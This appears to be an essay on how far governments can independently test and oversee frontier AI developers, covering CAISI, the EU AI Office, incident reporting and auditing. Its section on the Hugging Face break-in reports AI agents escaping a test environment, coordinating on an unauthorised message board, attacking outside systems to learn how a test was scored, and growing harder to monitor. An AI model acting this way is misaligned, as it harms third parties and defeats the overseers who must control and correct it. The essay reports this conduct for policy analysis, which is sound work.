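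Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive both trace the government's order to a warning from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on older and weaker models. Several could find the same software weaknesses, and every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but an expert agency could have checked it by running the same prompts. There is no public record of any agency doing so before the order.

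Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and government testers at CAISI evaluated the safeguards before and after the change. CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were, in Anthropic's words, "extraordinarily strong". Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Commerce Secretary Lutnick confirmed the end of the restrictions. CAISI's tests may have helped to reverse the decision, but the order itself is evidence of the government's power over releases and only weak evidence of its skill at testing.

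Five Democratic senators later asked what standard officials had applied, and how the administration would distinguish an isolated way round a safeguard from an unacceptable capability (Senator Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). They also noted that OpenAI had limited access to its new GPT-5.6 in June after talks with the administration. A published answer would help show whether tests or negotiations decided these cases.

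### Why partnerships can mislead

Signed agreements with AI companies don't show that a government has tested any models, though governments often announce them as progress in testing. OpenAI was among the first companies to sign voluntary agreements with the American and British institutes, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). In May 2026 CAISI expanded its collaborations with industry, and its director said that they would help to "scale our work in the public interest" (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026)). This gave CAISI an opportunity to test more models, but only a list of completed tests would show whether it did.

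Later that month, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the Commerce Department removed the part of its website that described agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, without explanation. Removing a web page doesn't cancel an agreement, so anyone counting agreements would have to guess whether the number had fallen. NIST's list of the centre's output also makes counting harder, because it mixes agreements with finished evaluations. One entry, for instance, records that CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit.

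A better record would state when the testers received each model, how many days they had before its release, and whether they could switch off its safeguards. These details matter because access to American models depends on the companies' consent. A company could grant two days with the public version and still call that government testing. UK AISI advertises "priority access to top models", but that phrase doesn't include any of these details.

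Companies may also supply the testing methods. OpenAI developed two of the public benchmarks that CAISI used to compare OpenAI's models with Chinese ones. This doesn't make the results wrong, since CAISI ran the tests itself and added others, but a government body that used only such benchmarks would show little expertise of its own. After the June dispute, Anthropic offered the government technical staff to work alongside government evaluators, a "significant" amount of computing power, and its own evaluations and tools. Officials could learn a good deal from this help, but it would also make it harder to tell whose skill produced a result, so a report on the tests should list what the company contributed.

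DualChem, released in October 2026, shows how to divide credit for testing between CAISI and its research partner Scale AI, a company that builds tests of AI systems. It is the partnership's first benchmark and has 600 questions about chemistry knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale tested about 30 models, which answered about half the questions correctly on average, and the best answered about 67% correctly. Models usually answered even when they identified a possible dangerous use.

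In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), a Scale executive said that the government chose chemistry as the subject and that Scale contributed its ability to build high-quality evaluations. Scale's research lead worked alongside CAISI's staff. On this evidence, CAISI deserves credit for identifying a gap and for whatever its staff added to the questions, though only the project's records could show what they added. It would deserve more credit if its staff later found errors in DualChem or wrote a second version without Scale.

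The benchmark also took 20 months from the partnership's announcement in February 2025, so counting the partnership as testing capacity at the start would have been well over a year too early.

### The halt to publication

In June 2026 Trump administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it tested, the Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June, citing unnamed sources. According to Gizmodo's summary, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, one of the officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The reported reason was that CAISI should pause while the government carried out an executive order on AI that President Trump had signed on 2 June. Officials were also increasingly worried that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The Journal's sources expected CAISI to keep testing models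 internally.

An institute can have good reason to keep some results secret. A detailed account of how a model breaks into a network could help an attacker, and UK AISI withholds its most dangerous tasks for the same reason. But an institute can publish scores, margins of error and a general description of its method without helping attackers, as both institutes had been doing.

The executive order assigned part of the work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, which were to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. It let the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. Some officials complained that this duplicated CAISI's existing work.

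Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June to object. He supported the NSA's role but argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI had used its reports to warn businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. He asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". In August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to justify the halt. He also asked why CAISI no longer published results on Chinese models' propaganda and censorship, which the administration had told it to study in the AI Action Plan.

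By then CAISI was publishing again, at least about Chinese models. It released its GLM-5.2 report on 17 July, 38 days after the Journal's story, followed by assessments of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. None of these reports included censorship results. NIST had published some in December 2025, but CAISI had already left them out of its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, before the June instruction.

The halt removed evidence of CAISI's skill, but it doesn't prove that CAISI became less skilled. The GLM-5.2 report shows that a month after the order, its staff could still build private tests, run a restricted American model and explain their statistics. Outsiders can now see much less of CAISI's work on new American models before release, which matters most for a release decision. The NSA's classified testing is even harder to judge, because there is no earlier public record to compare it with.

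An auditor with security clearance could recover some of the missing evidence. For each secret test, the auditor would compare the agency's dated predictions with what outside researchers found after the model's release. For example, if the agency predicted in May that a model could not break into a certain kind of network, and independent testers saw it do so in July, the auditor could count the error without publishing the test.

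## How far governments still rely on what companies report

A sceptic can accept that governments hired testers and published good work, and still doubt that they became much more competent. The argument runs as follows:

- Competent overseers check companies' claims themselves.
- Governments mostly accept the tests that AI companies run on their own models.
- Therefore governments have not become much more competent.

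This argument concerns self-reporting, meaning oversight that relies on tests and statements produced by the company being overseen. Both premises are partly true, but the conclusion would not follow even if they were wholly true, because officials can rely on a company's word for reasons other than ignorance.

### What regulators of aircraft and medicines check

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI rely "entirely" on tests by the developers or by outside firms that the developers choose. It contrasts AI developers with drug companies, which can't certify that their own medicines are safe, and aircraft makers, which have to go through independent testing.

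Regulators in older industries also work mainly from company data. A drug company designs and pays for the trials of its own medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration receives the data on individual patients, and its statisticians can rerun the analysis. The agency can also inspect the clinics and refuse approval. American carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal standards, while a government agency crash-tests some of the cars and, as ABC News notes, publishes the results.

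Governments also use inspections to check self-reported information outside AI. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) describes how American laboratories that handle dangerous germs and toxins must tell the government who has access to these materials and how they are secured. Inspectors then confirm what the laboratories disclosed.

Checking a sample can be enough to deter false claims. If a company makes *k* false claims and the regulator checks a randomly chosen fraction *q* of all its claims, then:

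*chance of catching at least one false claim ≈ 1 − (1 − q)^k*

A regulator that checks a fifth of a company's claims has a 67% chance of catching the company if five claims are false, but only a 20% chance if one is. Both figures hold only if the regulator would recognise a false claim when checking it, which takes expertise.

Aviation shows how delegation can fail. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying its aircraft. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and investigators for a US House committee later found that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the plane's flight-control software from the agency. The agency had engineers and strong legal powers but had not used them to check what Boeing said about the software. After the crashes, it grounded the plane and took back from Boeing the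 job of approving each new one for flight.

The first premise is therefore too strong. A competent overseer can check any important claim and chooses well which ones to check, but doesn't check everything.

### Recording who produced and who checked each fact

To measure how much a regulator relies on company reports, a researcher can list every fact the regulator used in a decision and record who produced it, who could have verified it and whether anyone did. If nobody did, the researcher should also record why.

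In the invented example below, a developer releasing a model in the EU tests it, hires an outside firm to examine one of the risks, and puts the results in a safety report. The developer sends the report to the EU AI Office, where an official copies seven facts into the office's file.

| Fact in the file | Who produced it | Who could check it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developer | AI Office, using records of chips and training time | Unchecked because staff had no time |
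| Score on a biology test | Developer | Any tester with access to the model | AI Office repeated the test and got a similar score |
| Score on a hacking test | Developer | Any tester with access to the model | UK AISI got a higher score by allowing more tokens |
| Share of harmful requests refused | Developer | Any user | AI Office found a way round the safeguards |
| Low risk of losing control of the model | Firm hired by the developer | AI Office, using the firm's records | Unchecked because nobody asked for the records |
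| Security of the model's weights | Developer | Security inspectors | Unchecked because the office had no suitable specialist |
| No serious incidents in internal tests | Developer | Anyone with the developer's logs | Unchecked because lawyers disputed whether the law applied |

The developer, or a firm it paid, produced all seven facts. Government testers checked three of them, so the reliance rate is:

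*reliance rate = unchecked facts / facts used = 4/7, or about 57%*

Only the missing security specialist is clear evidence that the office lacked expertise. The failure to ask for the outside firm's records might be another sign, if officials did not realise that the records would show how hard the firm had looked. A shortage of time and a legal dispute caused the other two gaps. Two regulators with the same reliance rate could therefore differ greatly in skill.

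The three checks also differ in value. Repeating the biology test with the developer's own questions would expose an invented score but not a badly designed test. UK AISI's hacking result is more informative because its testers changed the method. However, it counts towards the AI Office's expertise only if the office's staff understand why the scores differ.

Measuring the reliance rate every year could show whether governments were becoming less dependent on company reports. The researcher would need to fix the list of facts in advance, since an office could otherwise improve its rate by leaving out the facts it found hardest to check. A 2022 rate is not available for comparison because governments did not keep such files on frontier models.

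### What AI companies have to report

The second premise, that governments mostly accept company tests, depends partly on what the law lets them do. The table compares the main regimes.

| Regime | What companies provide | What public bodies can do beyond reading it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Technical documents, safety frameworks, model reports, incident reports | Demand information, test models, order changes, impose fines |
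| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, a report on each new frontier model, incident reports | Sue for penalties |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety plans, incident reports | Assess developers through a new state office, sue for penalties |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Early access to models, if companies agree | Run classified tests of hacking ability |
| US pact of September 2026 | Internal controls, audits for company boards | No stated powers |

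Under the EU's Code of Practice, which outside experts drafted, developers of the riskiest models describe their own safety arrangements. For example, a developer must assign responsibility for overseeing, owning and monitoring risk and for providing assurance about it, and explain the arrangement in its safety framework. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) includes a detailed checklist for this. An official could use the checklist to find a missing job title, but would have to interview staff to learn whether the person in the job can stop a release.

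In November 2026, campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament wrote to EU leaders, saying that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. According to Uuk, they asked the EU to build the capacity to verify details such as the compute a company used and its test results.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, report on new models before release and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents. That office mainly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, so it would need AI specialists to notice what a report left out. The law penalises false statements about catastrophic risk but does not set up state testing of models. New York's RAISE Act, which was due to take effect in January 2027, gives companies 72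 hours to report a safety incident.

The federal pact relies on companies even more. President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed it on 29 September 2026. Duball calls it a continuation of the US "self-regulatory framework" in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump told reporters, "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing", according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The companies promised to adopt strong internal controls, have an independent auditor assess them, and set up a board committee to review the auditors' reports. They were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

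Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that the auditors were to be hired by 31 December, with control standards and board reviews due in January. By early November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. Trump had suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the whole effort. If that committee has no staff who can understand an audit of a frontier model, nobody in government will be able to assess the evidence the pact produces.

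Outside auditors reduce the government's dependence on developers only if they are free to reach conclusions the developers dislike. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies, so that a developer could not pick a lenient one. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would instead let the government authorise several competing private bodies. Developers that chose to be certified by one would be protected from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Both schemes would need fewer government testers than direct oversight, but officials would still have to be able to recognise a poor auditor.

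The executive order of June 2026 could do more to reduce reliance on company tests. Under the order, the government asks developers of models with advanced hacking abilities for access for up to 30 days before the first release to trusted partners. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. People outside the government would have to trust the agency's judgment.

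### How the Commission has used its powers

In 2024, McKernon and colleagues wrote that governments had to rely on whatever information AI developers volunteered. That stopped being true in the EU on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, test models, require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

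The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers. Mätzler found that the "simple request for information" was more complicated than its name suggests. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission asked developers how much access they gave outside evaluators and what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations. The answers would help an official judge whether an outside evaluation was thorough or a formality. The Commission also asked how companies protected their models from theft and monitored their use. It separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

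A legal demand lets the AI Office choose the questions, but the company still produces the answers. The company risks a penalty if it stays silent on an awkward subject, and it can be fined for a misleading reply. But the AI Office needs other evidence to detect a misleading reply, such as its own tests, a rival account or a whistleblower. It has opened reporting channels for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on the models.

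In September, a Commission spokesman said the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). So far the Commission has made little visible use of its stronger powers. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

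Four months without a compulsory model test is weak evidence that the AI Office can't run one. The office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", according to Wilson Sonsini, and a test may not be the best way to investigate a past incident. The share of false or incomplete answers that the office catches would be better evidence. An auditor could estimate this later by comparing companies' replies with documents revealed in lawsuits or investigations.

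The US Federal Trade Commission used older powers to subpoena OpenAI and Anthropic over possible breaches of consumer protection law. It confirmed the subpoenas in October 2026, CBS News reported, and reportedly sought documents on safety incidents and safeguards. The agency can act against deceptive business practices, so a company's published safety claims can create legal risk even if no AI law required the company to make them. The subpoenas are evidence of the agency's power to obtain information, but its technical skill will be easier to judge from how it uses the documents.

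### Who found out about the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal test of hacking ability and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The traces of the attack were in the two companies' systems, which AI regulators do not routinely monitor. OpenAI disclosed the break-in publicly and reported it to the EU AI Office, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026).

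METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, published its own brief investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test was scored. METR has no legal power to demand a company's records, so such investigations depend on the company's cooperation.

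The AI Office's known contribution was to ask questions. It found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic was involved because its Claude model had attacked three outside organisations during testing. By 9 October the Commission had requested information from both companies, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that day. It asked about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, which suggests that officials were following the research.

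None of this shows whether the AI Office's staff could have done METR's work. An auditor could test that by giving a few of them the same records, without METR's conclusions, and comparing their findings with METR's. If the findings were similar, the office's problem would be access to records rather than skill.

A second OpenAI incident showed a bigger weakness in self-reporting. In September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit a security flaw. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that the company had not sent the AI Office a formal report on this incident, or on another in which its agents used a German-language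 website as a makeshift forum.

OpenAI had therefore formally reported one of these three incidents. This does not prove it broke the law, because the Act requires reports only of "serious incidents" and does not make clear how serious an incident must be. But a regulator that relied on formal reports alone would have missed the other two.

If companies and outside researchers search independently, their lists can be used to estimate how many incidents nobody has found:

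*estimated total = (incidents reported by companies × incidents found by outsiders) / incidents on both lists*

Suppose companies report 12 incidents in a year, outsiders find 10, and four appear on both lists. Companies reported 40% of the incidents outsiders found, so if they reported the same share of all incidents, the total is 30, and 12 are on neither list. The true total is probably higher, because the most conspicuous incidents are likely to appear on both lists, which lowers the estimate. Both lists must also use the same definition of an incident.

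### When reliance is not a sign of ignorance

High reliance on companies today does not show that officials rely on them because they lack expertise, or that officials' expertise is little better than it was in 2022. The sceptic's conclusion depends on both claims.

Governments may rely on what companies report because they lack legal power rather than expertise. CAISI tests unreleased American models only with their developers' agreement. Even the European Commission's powers may not cover everything that matters, because the AI Act exempts research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that such an incident could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If a court disagreed,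 the AI Office might still depend on companies' accounts of their internal tests, however skilled its staff.

A lack of money can also make governments rely on what companies report. A skilled tester without enough computing power may have to accept a company's result on long tasks, as UK AISI's work on token budgets suggests. To separate the effect of money from that of skill, a researcher could look at what happens after a budget increase. If a body soon checks more claims with the same staff, those staff already had the skill.

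Some facts will always come mainly from the developer. Ball lists tasks for which only a frontier developer could take primary responsibility, including watching for illicit requests and checking training data for security weaknesses. An outsider could audit a sample of that work but could not sensibly repeat all of it, so even an excellent regulator's reliance rate would stay well above zero.

The sceptic's argument also provides little evidence about change over time. UK AISI and CAISI can now check some claims about hacking ability that no British or American government body was checking in 2022. For example, CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro contradicted its developer's account of how far it lagged behind American models. The sceptic's argument is stronger for facts inside companies, such as security arrangements and incidents during internal tests. Governments now receive more information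 about these, but the public record contains few cases of officials verifying it.

Governments' continued reliance on companies counts against the claim that they can oversee frontier AI independently, but some public bodies could still have become more expert.

### What contractor figures do and do not imply

Government departments also depend on companies to build AI tools for them. Brookings found that contractors took part in about 63% of the 2025 federal AI projects for which agencies named the type of developer. Among projects already in use, the share was 72%, and agencies had built the rest entirely in-house. Projects not yet in use were split roughly evenly between those involving contractors and those done entirely in-house.

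The 63% figure for contractor involvement is a poor estimate for the government as a whole, because agencies gave information about the developer for only a little over 1,600 of the roughly 3,600 projects in the federal inventory. The overall share would be about 28% if none of the other projects involved contractors, and about 84% if all of them did.

Brookings offers two explanations for the higher contractor share among projects in use. Agencies may have become better at building AI themselves, so newer projects rely less on contractors. Or agencies may be able to build prototypes but need outside help to turn them into working services. Following the same projects for several years would help distinguish these explanations, because if the second is right, many in-house projects would stall or pass to a contractor before launch.

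Neither explanation implies much about the oversight of frontier developers. A hospital agency may hire a contractor to build a scheduling tool while a separate team at CAISI tests models with its own software. The contractor figures have some limited relevance to expertise, because an agency that buys an AI system needs someone who can question the seller's claims. A researcher could look for contracts that gave the agency the right to test the system, and check whether its staff did so and rejected anything.

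### Staff recruited from AI companies

Governments can reduce their dependence on what AI companies report by hiring people who have worked at them. A former developer knows which tests a company probably ran but left out of its report, and what logs it keeps. If the company says it can't produce certain records, someone who used to maintain them can tell whether that is true.

The same experience can bias a tester, who may trust former colleagues too readily, hope to return to the company or still own its shares. A grievance could bias a tester the other way. People trained at the same few companies may also share assumptions about which risks are important, and conflict-of-interest rules would not remove that problem.

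American ethics rules generally keep new federal officials away from matters involving a recent employer for a year, unless their agency gives permission. They also restrict work on matters in which an official has a financial interest. These rules protect independence but leave fewer staff available to test some companies' models. If six of a centre's 20 testers had recently left the same company, only 14 could test that company's next model without permission.

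A public body could measure the bias instead of assuming it. Testers would rate the seriousness of failures by models from several companies, without seeing the companies' names. They would then rate a similar set with the names shown. Suppose that, when the names appear, former employees of one company lower their average rating of its failures from 6.0 to 5.2 out of 10, while other testers lower theirs from 6.1 to 5.9. The estimated bias is:

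*(5.2 − 6.0) − (5.9 − 6.1) = −0.6 points*

Subtracting the other testers' change removes the effect of any difference between the two sets of failures that affects all testers. In a small institute, the result might depend on two or three people, so several institutes would need to pool their data. Former employees may also recognise their old company's models even when they are unlabelled, which would make the bias look smaller than it is.

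Staff on loan from a company need closer attention than people who have left one, because the company still employs them. If the staff Anthropic offered to lend to the government chose the tests or interpreted the results for Anthropic's own models, the government would again be relying on self-reporting, even if it published the report under its own name.
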